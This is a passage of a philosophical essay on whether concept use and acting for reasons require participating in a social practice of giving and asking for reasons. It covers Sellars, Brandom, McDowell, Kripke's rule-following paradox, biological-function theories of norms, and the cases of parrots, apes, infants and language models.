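# Discursive and non-discursive creatures: does sapience require being answerable to reasons?

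## The question and its terms

In recent philosophy of mind, a discursive creature is one that uses concepts: it makes judgments, draws inferences and gives reasons. Adult humans are the standard example, and philosophers disagree about who or what else qualifies. In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Robert Brandom considers a parrot trained to say "That's red" in exactly the circumstances in which a person would report something red, and asks what the person has that the parrot lacks.

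Brandom answers that the person understands what she has said, and he explains understanding in terms of inference. She treats "it's red" as following from "it's scarlet", as implying "it's coloured" and as ruling out "it's green". Her remark can therefore serve as a reason for saying something further, and someone can ask her for a reason for it, so she has made a move in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. The parrot does none of this. Its noise means nothing to it, though a bystander may draw conclusions from the noise as he would from a gauge.

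Brandom stipulates that his parrot makes the noise but none of the inferences. Whether actual parrots are so limited is an empirical question. Jeremy Wanderer (2008) notes in *Parrots*, a chapter of his book on Brandom, that John Locke had already begun his discussion of language with the difference between human talk and parrot talk. Wanderer grants that this starting point can look like human chauvinism, but replies that the aim is to find the criteria by which people in practice count one another as "we", which need not involve disparaging parrots.

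Even so, starting from the difference between concept users and simpler creatures is a choice. In *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom says one can begin with what concept users share with simpler organisms and devices and work up to concept use, as he takes Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan to do, or begin with what is special about concept use and fit the simpler cases in afterwards. He takes the second route, admits that it risks neglecting the similarities, and says that he is only sketching his commitments there, without arguing for them. The parrot example therefore raises the question without settling it.

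### Six cases

The parrot and the person share a reliable differential response, a disposition to react in one way to things of one kind and differently to others. Even inanimate things have such dispositions. Iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, and Brandom is willing to say that to this extent iron classifies them. Thermostats and land mines do the same.

Sentience is the kind of awareness that awake animals have. The word is also commonly used, especially in writing about animal welfare, for the capacity to feel, for example to be in pain or to enjoy something. The two may always occur together, but nobody should assume that they do, and an argument about feeling should be labelled as one. Brandom mostly uses the word in the first sense. He also thinks the difference between a sentient parrot and an insentient thermostat hardly matters for explaining knowledge, since neither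 applies concepts. Applying concepts is part of sapience, which is conceptual understanding, or the capacity to judge and to act on one's judgments.

Any answer to the question about the parrot has consequences for at least six kinds of thing. A thermostat only responds reliably to temperature. A parrot also has animal awareness and can produce a form of words. A chimpanzee has no words of its own but seems resourceful in pursuing its ends. A two-year-old child has some words, and adults prompt and correct her as if she could already give and ask for reasons, though they hold her to very little of what she says. Everyone agrees that an adult speaker is sapient. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

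Language models don't fit the order of the list, because they produce on request the sentences people use to justify themselves, yet they are not animals. Leonardo Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's own theory to argue that an AI system is a rational agent of the relevant kind if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. The *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* draws on similar materials to reach the opposite conclusion, that sophisticated behaviour is not enough because understanding depends on normative statuses that current models lack. Before today's models existed, Brandom wrote about the general case in the preface to his Dewey Lectures at Fudan University, *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018). He lists child development, the passage from non-linguistic primates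 to humans and "artificial sapience" among the subjects that his approach might help with. He assumes there that computers are not sentient, because they are not alive, and treats their sapience as a separate matter.

### The space of reasons

The idea behind Brandom's game comes from Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Sellars asks what makes an utterance of "This is green" an expression of knowledge. One proposal is that the speaker has a reliable habit of saying those words when, and only when, she is looking at something green in standard conditions. Sellars associates this proposal with what H. H. Price called the "thermometer view", and finds two obstacles to it.

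The utterance must have some authority, and the proposal meets this requirement fairly well, because the habit is reliable enough for a listener to infer from the words that something green is there. But the speaker must also recognise that authority herself. She has to know that her saying "This is green" in such conditions is a good sign of green things. This takes much more than the concept green, since she also needs some idea of what it is to make a report and of which conditions are standard for seeing colours, knowledge that even a perfectly reliable thermometer lacks.

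This looks like a regress. To know that her reports are reliable, a speaker would need earlier observations, which would require still earlier knowledge of reliability, and so on. Sellars answers that the objection mistakes what people do when they call a state knowledge. They are placing it in "the logical space of reasons", the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing it empirically. The speaker has to be able to justify her report now. If need be, she can cite things she remembers from years ago, even if she did not know them at the time. Her early utterances of "This is green" may have sounded just like her later ones without expressing any knowledge.

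Sellars warns against picturing a child who is learning her first language, like the two-year-old, as someone who already has a dim grasp of facts, kinds and resemblances and is only finding out what people call them. He denies that there is any awareness of this "logical space" before or apart from learning a language. The child may have sensations of red, but he distinguishes those from being aware of something as red. Much of the later dispute about animals and infants is over whether to accept this strong thesis about awareness and language.

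Sellars was reworking an idea of Immanuel Kant's. *From Empiricism to Expressivism*, by Brandom, credits Kant with seeing that judgments and intentional actions differ from anything non-discursive creatures do because we are responsible for them. They are commitments, and they bring a standing obligation to have reasons. Sellars kept the obligation but moved the discussion from the mind to language, so that grasping a concept became mastering the use of a word. Brandom then made the social side central, with an account of how speakers keep track of what each has committed herself to and is entitled to say. John McDowell, also at Pittsburgh, gives most weight to the individual's ability to respond to reasons as reasons. His *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* argues that Sellars's remark about knowledge extends to all conceptual thought, so that someone idly thinking of a celestial city is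 in the space of reasons as much as someone who knows that the tie in front of her is green.

### What "reason" can mean

That last phrase needs care because "reason" has several uses, and it is easy to confuse them when arguing about animals. Suppose a cook touches the hot handle of an iron pan.

A woman touches a hot handle, and her hand jerks back before she has had time to think. The heat is the reason her hand moved, but "reason" here means only a cause, as when rust is the reason a gate sticks, because she had no purpose in mind when she moved it.

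The heat also counts in favour of using a cloth, which makes it a normative reason whether or not the cook has noticed that the handle is hot. If she notices and fetches a cloth because the handle is hot, the same fact is also her motivating reason, the consideration she acted on.

Normative and motivating reasons can differ. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Reasons for Action* (2016, revised 2024) describes a corrupt chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce obesity in children, which is a good reason for it, but she introduces it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. An earlier version of the entry uses Othello, who kills Desdemona because, as he supposes, she has been unfaithful. She has not, so nothing favours the killing. His motivating reason is the supposed infidelity, but the fact that he believes in it is what explains the killing.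 Likewise, an observer who explains a chimpanzee's behaviour by what it believes has not yet shown what consideration, if any, the chimpanzee acted on.

The two versions of the entry also define a motivating reason differently, and the difference matters for animals. The earlier version defines it as a reason that the agent takes to count in favour of the action, and the revised version defines it as a reason that guides the action. The earlier definition implies that a creature that cannot regard anything as counting in favour of anything has no motivating reasons, which partly settles the question about apes and infants before any evidence is considered. The revised definition leaves the question open, though the new wording may only have been meant to be simpler.

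McDowell draws the line at responding to a reason as a reason. He accepts that an animal fleeing a predator is doing what makes sense in its situation, and that it responds to something that is in fact a reason for fleeing. He even allows that it is in some sense justified in taking itself to be in danger. But in his view it does not respond to the danger as a reason. To do that, it would have to be able to step back from its inclination to run, ask whether it should be so inclined, and decide that it should. He requires only the ability, so the cook who reaches for a cloth need not deliberate, as long as she could have. Even so, this requirement is stronger than the phrase "responding to a reason as a reason" implies. The phrase means being moved by a consideration because one takes it to count in favour, and a creature could arguably do that without being able to question its own inclinations.

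A creature is answerable for what it has said or done if others can properly demand that it justify, correct or withdraw it. If the cook has used somebody's clean shirt as her cloth, the owner can ask her why, and it is no defence that she grabbed it without thinking. So people can be answerable for things they did for no reason. A thermostat that misreads the temperature is not answerable for the error, because its owner can recalibrate it or throw it away but cannot seriously ask it to withdraw the reading.

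### Three claims

The tradition that runs from Sellars to Brandom and McDowell contains several views, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

The *norm claim* is that to have concepts is to be bound by conceptual norms, which are standards for when it is correct to apply a concept or infer with it. On this view, someone who calls a ripe tomato green has made a mistake, not merely done something unusual. Explaining that difference is the hard problem of rule-following. The *reasons claim* is that only a creature with concepts can act for reasons. The *practice claim* is that conceptual norms bind only those who take part in a social, linguistic practice of giving and asking for reasons.

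Together, these three claims form an argument. Whoever acts for reasons has concepts, whoever has concepts is under conceptual norms, and whoever is under conceptual norms takes part in the practice. It follows that nothing without language acts for a reason, so a chimpanzee choosing a stick does not act for one. The argument is valid, but it needs all three claims, and a philosopher can accept any one of them without accepting the others.

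One can accept the norm claim and reject the reasons claim. On this view, judging is subject to norms, but the chimpanzee that picks the longer stick because the food is far away acts for a reason and need not judge anything. One can also hold that acting for reasons takes concepts but deny that concepts take a linguistic practice, in which case the chimpanzee may have concepts and act for reasons. *Brandom and the brutes*, an article in *Synthese*, challenges the practice claim while accepting Brandom's idea that the content of a thought depends on its role in inference. It argues that he has no good reason to reserve such contents for those who can offer and ask for reasons. Finally, one can accept the practice claim alone, holding that conceptual norms exist only among speakers but that having a concept is just sorting things reliably and flexibly, which involves no norms. Plenty of other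 animals would then have concepts.

Whether McDowell accepts the reasons claim depends on what "acting for a reason" means. If it means doing what makes sense in the light of something that is in fact a reason, he does not accept the claim, because the fleeing animal does that. If it means acting on a reason appreciated as such, he accepts the claim and adds that only language users can do this. Two people can therefore agree about everything dogs do but disagree about whether dogs act for reasons.

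They may also disagree about what dogs do, and evidence can help with that. In his Dewey Lectures, Brandom separates the empirical question of how a creature manages cognition from the philosophical question of what counts as cognition. All three claims answer the philosophical question, so no experiment will refute them directly. But their defenders support them with statements about what language makes possible, and experiments can test some of those. McDowell writes that being able to say how things are enables someone to step back from a circumstance and ask whether it is a reason for what it inclines her to do. If an animal without language could be shown to check its own inclinations against the evidence, that would be a serious problem for his view.

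## Following a rule and merely conforming to a regularity

The norm claim goes back to Kant, who, as Brandom reads him, held that people are responsible for their judgments. The concepts in a judgment are rules that determine what the person judging has committed herself to. In *From German Idealism to American Pragmatism—and Back*, Brandom (2014) calls this responsibility a "task responsibility", meaning that whoever judges takes on some work.

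Suppose a shopkeeper judges that a banknote is genuine. She ought to have a reason for thinking so, and to accept what follows, for instance that her bank will take the note. She also ought to give up whatever the judgment rules out. If she notices that the note has no watermark, and believes that all genuine notes have one, she ought to give up at least one of the three beliefs. If she keeps them all, she has failed to do what she ought, even if most shopkeepers would do the same. Kant called the result of meeting these obligations the "synthetic unity of apperception", a body of judgments that support one another and do not conflict.

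A whole judgment is the smallest thing anyone can be responsible for in this way. The shopkeeper makes no commitment by saying the word "genuine" on its own. Kant's predecessors started with concepts, combined them into judgments, and combined judgments into inferences. Brandom credits Kant with reversing this order by understanding a concept as what it contributes to the judgments in which it occurs.

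This is why a judgment can be incorrect and not merely unusual. A shopkeeper who accepts a forgery has made a mistake even if every shopkeeper in town accepts it. Saying that concepts are rules only begins to explain this, because it leaves open what it is to follow a rule.

### Rules that need further rules

Wittgenstein argues in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that following a rule takes more than having it in mind and consulting it. He imagines a builder's assistant who receives written signs and looks each one up in a table, with signs in one column and pictures of building stones in the other. The table is the assistant's rule, but he could read it straight across, or diagonally, so that each sign goes with the picture one row down. Someone could add a diagram of arrows to show him how to read the table, but then he would have to know how to read the arrows.

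Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, puts the same problem in terms of words. Suppose that to mean green by "green" is to have grasped a rule for applying the word to all and only green things. A speaker could take this rule to require "green" for green things until tomorrow and for blue things afterwards. (The example is based on Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue".) To exclude that interpretation, she would need a rule for interpreting the first rule, and she could misinterpret that one too. The rule has a content that she has to understand, so if understanding always requires a further rule, she can never begin to follow it.

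People do consult rules, for example when filling in a tax return, but the regress shows that consulting a rule depends on an ability to go on correctly without consulting anything. Wittgenstein concludes that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". Brandom draws the related conclusion that the rules people can state must rest on norms implicit in what they do.

### Regularities that fit too many rules

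Regularism, the simplest account of such norms, holds that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way. A parrot that says "red" whenever it sees something red would then be following a rule for the word. The charge that language models merely conform to regularities in text depends on rule-following being more than regular behavior.

The best-known argument that there must be more comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Somebody now asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that, if she wants to use "plus" as she has always meant it, she should answer 5. Perhaps what she meant was not addition but another function, which Kripke calls "quus":

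x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. "Plus" and a rule called "quus" give the same answers for all her sums, but for 68 and 57, "plus" gives 125 and "quus" gives 5. Her record fits both rules equally well. It also fits a rule that first departs from addition at 58, and infinitely many others like it.

Nobody seriously thinks that the woman meant "quus", but it is hard to say what fact about her makes it false that she did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, common sense holds that we meant something definite by our words in the past, and that this determines how we ought to use them now. Kripke's sceptic denies that we meant anything definite. He claims that even God, looking into the woman's mind, would find nothing there to settle the matter, so the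 problem is not that the evidence is hard to get.

She might reply that she had a method for adding two numbers, which was to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count them all. But she has only ever counted small heaps, so by "count" she may have meant "quount", which is to count in the usual way unless one of the merged heaps had 57 or more marbles, and then to answer 5. If she explains "count" in other words, those words can be reinterpreted in the same way, and the regress of rules returns.

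Kripke never said that he accepted any of this. He was presenting Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* stress. Some philosophers think that a fact does settle what the woman meant. According to the encyclopedia's main entry, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, the two most discussed views among them are that the fact is about her dispositions and that it doesn't reduce to anything more basic.

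A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and the woman may likewise have been disposed all along to say 125. Kripke has two objections to explaining what she meant by appeal to such dispositions. The first, as Paul Boghossian explains in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), is that meaning addition has consequences for endlessly many sums. She has no disposition to answer correctly when the numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The second is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, a simple dispositional account implies that she means some odd function that she computes perfectly. Brandom relies on this second objection. He argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that if whatever someone is disposed to do is right for that reason, there is no longer any difference between right and wrong.

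Hattiangadi thinks that Brandom gives up on dispositions too quickly, and she has a point. A defender can appeal to what the woman would say with unlimited time, memory and attention. Physicists idealise similarly when they describe a gas whose molecules take up no room. But it's not clear that anyone can describe the ideal adder without saying that she gives the sum, whereas a physicist can describe the ideal gas without mentioning the result she wants. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis argued instead that some functions and properties are objectively more natural than others and therefore better candidates for what someone means, which would favour "plus" over "quus". Anyone who accepts that ranking can reject the sceptic's rule without mentioning society.

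### Treating a performance as correct

Brandom takes neither route. His alternative is easiest to see by comparison with chess. Peregrin (2014) points out in *Inferentialism* that the rules of chess give a rook its role, whereas a hammer merely has uses. Any piece of wood can serve as a rook, no matter how people have moved it before. Peregrin thinks words get their meanings from rules in the same way.

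However, the rules of chess are written down, and the regress shows that the most basic rules of language can't all be. Brandom proposes that people establish norms by treating what others do as correct or incorrect. He follows Hegel, who, as Brandom reads him, kept Kant's idea that concepts bind us but explained the binding by social practices of recognition. *Making It Explicit* illustrates the proposal with a community of ancestors who do not yet talk. Nobody may enter a certain hut without showing a leaf from a sacred tree, and the others beat anyone who tries. They can't state this rule, but in practice they treat entering without a leaf as wrong.

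On Brandom's account, an act is incorrect because members of the community take it to be incorrect, and he first explains this attitude as a disposition to punish the act. The punishment may be a beating, or it may be a change in what the offender is allowed to do, such as losing the right to attend a festival. The second kind of punishment can't be described without normative words. Brandom never promises to eliminate such words. He says it is "norms all the way down", and goes on to describe speakers who keep score of one another's commitments.

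He needs to say this because his own argument against regularism also applies to beatings. A habit of beating people is a regularity, and any finite series of beatings fits many rules.

Hattiangadi argues that he can't avoid both indeterminacy and the regress. She imagines two members of a community that has practices but no concepts yet. John points at something and says "that's red". Emma, hearing him, becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances but not others, and later she does. He may have broken a commitment to say "that's not blue", or a commitment to say "that's not grue". Emma can't have had either in mind, because by hypothesis she has no concepts. Her dispositions alone don't settle which commitment she attributed to him, just as a record of small sums doesn't settle that someone meant "plus". If Emma instead punishes John because she correctly judges that he has broken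 a particular commitment, she must already grasp the rules by which she judges, and the regress starts again.

Hattiangadi considers several replies open to Brandom. He could say that creatures without concepts can detect what is correct, but that would require norms to exist before anyone takes anything to be correct, and he wants to explain norms as our creation. He could say instead that we supply the standards when we interpret John and Emma as having a normative practice, much as an anthropologist uses her own standards to make sense of strangers. But John and Emma were supposed to show how a practice without explicit thought can come before one with it. If their practice needs our explicit thoughts to count as normative, it depends on what it was supposed to precede. Gideon Rosen (1997) similarly objected to the idea that taking something to be correct could come before its being correct.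 Money may owe its value to people's attitudes, but those attitudes already have contents, and Brandom needs to explain how attitudes get their contents.

Brandom could instead take norms for granted and explain only how conceptual content arises from them. Hattiangadi admits that most of his book does this, but objects that he also claims to meet Wittgenstein's challenge and, unlike McDowell, gives no argument for dismissing it. McDowell denies that a thought just "stands there" waiting for an interpretation. If he is right, the regress never starts. In *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, Lauer (2009) defends a reading of Brandom that avoids both reducing norms and arguing in a circle, though he concedes that this reading requires correcting what Brandom says about his own project.

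Hattiangadi's argument seems decisive against Brandom if he is trying to derive norms from beatings. It is much weaker if he starts from norms, but then he has not explained where they come from. Either way, he accepts in his 1997 replies to critics that there can be norms implicit in practices that are "prelinguistic (and so nonconceptual)". The hut-dwellers have no language but are already bound by a norm. So the practice claim, that only participants in a linguistic practice are bound by conceptual norms, doesn't follow from the fact that concepts involve norms alone. Brandom needs a separate argument that only talk can institute the kind of norms that govern concepts.

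It isn't obvious that following a rule requires a society. Simon Blackburn argued in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984) that a community is no better placed than an individual to answer Kripke's sceptic. A community's past behaviour is also finite, and a community can also be disposed to make mistakes.

### Norms from biological function

A heart that stops pumping has failed, whether or not anyone treats it as having failed. Ruth Millikan bases a theory of thought and language on this kind of failure in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She explains functions by their history. Hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped it, which helps explain why animals with hearts survived and reproduced. A function doesn't depend on what most members of a kind do, since sperm are for fertilising eggs even though most never do. Failing is therefore different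 from being unusual, and no community had to establish that difference.

Millikan applies this to Kripke's puzzle in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). A male hoverfly that sees a female pass has to turn to intercept her, and the right turn depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. One can invent a deviant rule that fits every turn hoverflies have made but has an exception for some speed that has never come up. Millikan replies that the rule without the exception explains how the fly's ancestors caught their mates, and the exception adds nothing to that explanation, so a fly that turned in line with the exception would be making a mistake.

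Fred Dretske appeals to learning as well as evolution. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he discusses a jay that eats a monarch butterfly, vomits, and avoids monarchs from then on. A state in the jay's brain indicates that such a butterfly is present, and through learning that state comes to control what the jay does because of what it indicates. Dretske says that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the butterfly's presence. Learning thus gives an individual animal standards that its species did not have to evolve.

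The standard test case is the frog. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in the wild are mostly flies, but they will also snap at a lead pellet. The frog seems to have mistaken the pellet for food, but whether it has depends on what the signal in its brain is for detecting. If the signal is for detecting small dark moving things, rather than flies or food, the frog has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor argued in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that appealing to natural selection can't settle which it is, because where frogs evolved, a frog that snapped at small dark moving things was thereby snapping at flies. This is the same problem as with "plus" and "quus".

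Millikan looks at what uses the signal. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when food reached their stomachs, so the signal means food, and producing it in response to a pellet is an error. Karen Neander thought that the job of the frog's visual system was to pick out small dark moving things. On her view, the frog sees the pellet correctly and is merely unlucky. Each answer gives a definite standard, but it is hard to see what further fact about frogs would settle which is right. In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske suggested that a creature can make a determinate error only if it can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. If so, the frog is a poor guide to whether functions can determine what counts as an error for an ape.

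Human concepts pose a separate problem, because our ancestors' survival did not depend on being able to add 68 and 57. Millikan says that learning mechanisms have general functions, from which new and quite specific functions derive. That may be right, but she still has to show that the best explanation of why learning arithmetic was useful refers to addition and not to some rule that agrees with it up to a point. Her answer about the hoverfly suggests how she might do this. It depends on a real difference between good and gerrymandered explanations, much as Lewis's answer depends on naturalness.

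Followers of Brandom object instead that a diseased heart is not responsible for anything. It falls short of a standard it never committed itself to meeting. This is true, but it counts against Millikan only if responsibility is part of having a concept, not something further that speakers acquire.

### Whether meaning is normative at all

In 2003 Hattiangadi accepted, for the sake of argument, Brandom's view that a theory of content has to account for norms. In her book *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007) she attacks that requirement itself. If "green" means green, then the word applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to others. But "correctly" here may mean only "truly", and a standard can classify things without prescribing what anyone ought to do. For example, an egg has to weigh at least 63 grams to meet the European standard for a large egg, but a 60-gram egg hasn't violated any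 obligation.

Lying is a useful test of whether meaning is normative. A man tells a burglar that there is no safe in the house, though there is one behind a painting. He uses "safe" with its ordinary meaning, since otherwise the lie wouldn't work, and what he says is false. Yet he may be doing exactly what he ought to do. The meaning of his words seems to imply only that he should not say this if he wants to tell the truth. Similarly, someone who wants to cross a frozen pond ought to check the thickness of the ice, but that doesn't make thickness a normative property.

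Brandom can reply that this picks the wrong norm. The man is bound by the commitment he undertakes in asserting something, not by a duty to speak truly. He has told the burglar that there is no safe, and he can't later say he meant only that there was no biscuit tin. This seems right about assertion, but assertion is public, and someone who silently thinks that there is a safe has asserted nothing. To extend the reply to thought, Brandom needs the claim he finds in Kant that judging is itself a way of making oneself responsible.

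Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss challenge that claim in *Against Content Normativity* (2009). Suppose there is a rule that one should believe something only if it is true. To follow this rule when wondering whether it is raining, a person would first have to find out whether it is raining. By then she already has the belief, so the rule can't guide her in forming it. A defender can answer that a rule may be a standard for assessing beliefs even if nobody uses it as a guide in forming them. But then it looks rather like the standard for eggs, which can be assessed without following any rule.

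These arguments mostly concern norms that are supposed to follow from meaning. Following Glüer and Wikforss, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* separates those from norms that determine meaning. Brandom's norms are of the determining kind, so he could concede that meaning something by a word creates no further duties and still hold that there would be no meanings without norms. Glüer and Wikforss reply with a version of the old regress. To follow a rule rather than merely conform to it, a person must be moved by it, and this seems to require a state of mind that already has content. If nobody need be moved by the rule, it adds nothing to the regularity in behaviour. Brandom has to answer that people can be moved by norms in practice before they can think about them, which Hattiangadi disputes in the case of John and Emma.

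Another objection is that rules of language, like those of chess, bind only people who agree to play. Kaluziński (2023), in *Rules, practices, and assessment of linguistic behaviour*, discusses critics who conclude that such rules are not genuinely normative, even if they determine what words mean. Anyone can stop playing chess, but it is less clear that an adult could stop having concepts by withdrawing her consent. Allan Gibbard (2012) takes a position in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, he holds that the concept of meaning is normative although the property of meaning is not. Saying what someone means would then partly be saying how she ought to use her words, but the facts that make the statement true could be ordinary natural ones.

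Much of this disagreement comes from the word "bound" in the norm claim. If being bound by a conceptual norm only means that there are correct and incorrect ways to apply the concept, Millikan can accept the claim, and so in substance can Hattiangadi, who doubts only that correctness brings obligations. An ape with a concept of food would be bound by norms in this thin sense, but that would not imply that it lives in a society or can talk. Kant and Brandom also mean that whoever judges is responsible for the judgment. The argument that animals cannot act for reasons needs this stronger reading, since a social practice could plausibly lead its members to hold one another responsible. But Kripke's example supports only the weaker reading, because one can settle whether 125 or 5 is the correct answer without deciding whether anybody is obliged to give it.

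## Brandom's account of concept use as a practice of giving reasons

For Brandom, the responsibility that Kant found in judgment is a responsibility to other people, who can hold a speaker to what she says much as they can hold her to a promise. A person who asserts something undertakes a commitment to the claim and to whatever follows from it. She also claims an entitlement, or right, to that commitment, which can come from good reasons or from somebody else's word. According to Brandom (2018), to understand a remark is to know what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it.

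People can have commitments to which they are not entitled. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom explains incompatibility with the example of a man who says that he will work in his office all day tomorrow and also that he will drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to either one rules out entitlement to the other. Because the man has committed himself to both claims, he is not entitled to either.

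Brandom counts this as an advantage over theories that identify a belief by what it causes. If beliefs are defined partly by the behaviour they cause, nobody can hold two that cause incompatible behaviour, so these theories have trouble explaining how people believe incompatible things. Their defenders either divide the mind into separately consistent parts or say that beliefs only make behaviour more likely. Brandom finds both answers ad hoc, though the second seems reasonable, since many causes only make their effects more likely.

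Some inferences pass on commitment. If a listener believes that all the yachts in the harbour are sloops, and a speaker says that the yacht *John B.* is there, the listener will take the speaker to be committed to the claim that it is a sloop, even if the speaker doesn't know what a sloop is. Others pass on only entitlement. A red sky at sunset is a reason to expect fine weather, but someone who sees it may still refuse to draw that conclusion because the barometer is falling.

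### Four moves in a conversation

Brandom uses the term "scorekeeping" for keeping track of speakers' commitments and entitlements. When someone makes an assertion, a listener adds to the speaker's score the claims she is now committed to, then those she is now entitled to, and finally removes her entitlement to anything incompatible with her commitments. The content of a sentence is, roughly, the rule for how asserting it would change any given score.

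Suppose Ann and Ben are looking at a coat on a hook in a bar. Ann has seen it before, in daylight. The table shows the score each keeps for the other, assuming Ben believes what Ann tells him about the light.

| Move | Ben's score for Ann | Ann's score for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says that it is scarlet | Committed to "scarlet", "red" and "coloured", and entitled to them by default | Committed to nothing so far, but entitled to repeat "scarlet" on her word |
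| Ben says that it is green | Still committed to "scarlet", but now owes a reason for it | Committed to "green" and "coloured"; owes a reason for "green"; no longer entitled to repeat "scarlet" |
| Ann says that she saw it in daylight and that the bar has green lighting, and asks what his reason is | Also committed to these two claims, which support "scarlet" and restore her entitlement to it | Still committed to "green", but not entitled to it unless he can answer her |
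| Ben takes it back | Committed and entitled to "scarlet", "red" and "coloured" | Committed to nothing about the colour, and again entitled to repeat "scarlet" |

Ben treats Ann as entitled to her opening claim although she has offered no reason for it. On Brandom's account, competent speakers are entitled to their claims by default until someone makes an incompatible claim with at least as good a standing. Without this default, every reason would need a further reason before anyone could use it.

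Ben could also have refused to answer or back down. The only penalty would have been that Ann stopped taking his word about the coat, whereas the hut-dwellers in *Making It Explicit* beat people who break their rule. If Ann and Ben's friend Cara had repeated Ann's claim and been challenged, she could have sent the challenger to Ann, because whoever makes an assertion takes on the job of defending it for everyone who relies on it.

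There is no official score. If Ben thought Ann was lying about the daylight, he would not restore her entitlement, so they would keep different scores for the same conversation.

Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that, contrary to Brandom's view, commitment and entitlement can't be analogous to obligation and permission, and doubts that commitment is normative at all. One difference is that people are normally permitted to do what they are obliged to do, whereas in the table Ben is committed to "green" after the third move without being entitled to it. Brandom could drop the analogy and still say that Ben is answerable for his claim, since Ann can properly demand that he defend or withdraw it.

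### Getting into language and out of it

Ann looked at the coat and said it was scarlet, without inferring it. Following Sellars, Brandom calls this a language-entry move, in which someone responds to her surroundings by making a claim. The reverse is a language-exit move, in which someone commits herself to doing something and then does it.

A trained parrot could respond reliably to scarlet things, as Ann does, but only Ann makes a claim that a listener can use as a premise and that she has to defend. Brandom calls the listener's step from "Ann says it's scarlet" to "it's scarlet" a reliability inference, and regards it as essentially social because one person's commitment gives another person an entitlement.

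Entry moves can conflict with what someone has already worked out. In one of Brandom's examples, a microbiologist concludes from a patient's symptoms that the bacteria in a sample are *E. coli*, which is Gram-negative. She then stains the sample and sees it turn purple, which means the bacteria are Gram-positive. Through no fault of her own, she now has incompatible commitments and is entitled to neither. Given what her words mean, she must revise something, but their meanings don't determine whether she should suspect the stain or the description of the symptoms. Mathematicians can reason at length without observations, but that doesn't show that someone could have concepts without ever making an entry move.

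Someone who has concluded "I shall raise my arm" makes an exit move by raising it. What people can do in this way, and what they can report, depends on how they are built and trained. Nobody can emit radio waves just by deciding to, or see just by looking that a chair once belonged to the emperor.

Brandom explains desire in terms of inference too. To want to stay dry is to endorse a pattern of reasoning that leads from "only opening my umbrella will keep me dry" to "I shall open my umbrella". Someone who accepts a rule that civil servants must treat the public with respect endorses a different pattern, which binds civil servants whatever they want. Someone who says "it is wrong to cause pain to no purpose" endorses one that binds everybody.

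This makes the claim about reasons look natural, because a creature that endorses no inferences has no desires of this kind to act on. But it is hard to believe that an ape sheltering from the rain doesn't want to stay dry. Beisecker (2012) points out in *From the grunts and groans of the cave…* that Brandom does allow animals a "practical intentionality", in which feedback guides them towards their goals. There are then two kinds of wanting, and Brandom has to explain why only one gives a creature reasons.

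### Entailment by incompatibility

Brandom defines entailment without mentioning truth:

*p* entails *q* if and only if everything incompatible with *q* is incompatible with *p*.

If I(*p*) is the set of claims incompatible with *p*, the condition is that I(*q*) is contained in I(*p*).

Anything incompatible with a coat's being red all over, such as its being green all over or colourless, is also incompatible with its being scarlet all over. So "the coat is scarlet all over" entails "the coat is red all over". The reverse entailment fails because a coat that is crimson all over is red but can't be scarlet all over.

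Brandom's example is that being a mammal entails being a vertebrate. This holds for imaginary cases as well as actual ones. His pet octopus is not a mammal, but if it were, it would be a vertebrate.

The definition explains why Ann is committed to "red" when she has only said "scarlet". To challenge "it's red", someone has to assert something incompatible with it, and by the definition that assertion is also incompatible with "it's scarlet". Every challenge to "red" is therefore a challenge to "scarlet", and Ann is already responsible for answering challenges to "scarlet". Similarly, anyone who may rely on her word for "scarlet" may rely on it for "red". Being committed to a claim consists in having this responsibility and this authority, so she is committed to both. Brandom argues in the same way that an inference that passes on commitment also passes on entitlement. The converse is false,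 since the red sky entitles people to expect fine weather without committing them to it.

A critic may say this reverses the order of explanation. "Red all over" and "green all over" seem incompatible because nothing can be both, not because speakers refuse to grant each other entitlement to both. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, traces Brandom's preference for starting with inference partly to his pragmatism about language. Inferring is something people do, so starting with it might connect what sentences mean with how people use them. That is a reason to try the approach, but not a decisive one, because people also point things out and refer to them.

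### Why a good reason can fail

If someone strikes a match, that is a good reason to think it will light. But "she struck the match" does not entail "it lit" in the sense just defined, because "it stayed unlit" is incompatible with "it lit" but compatible with her having struck it.

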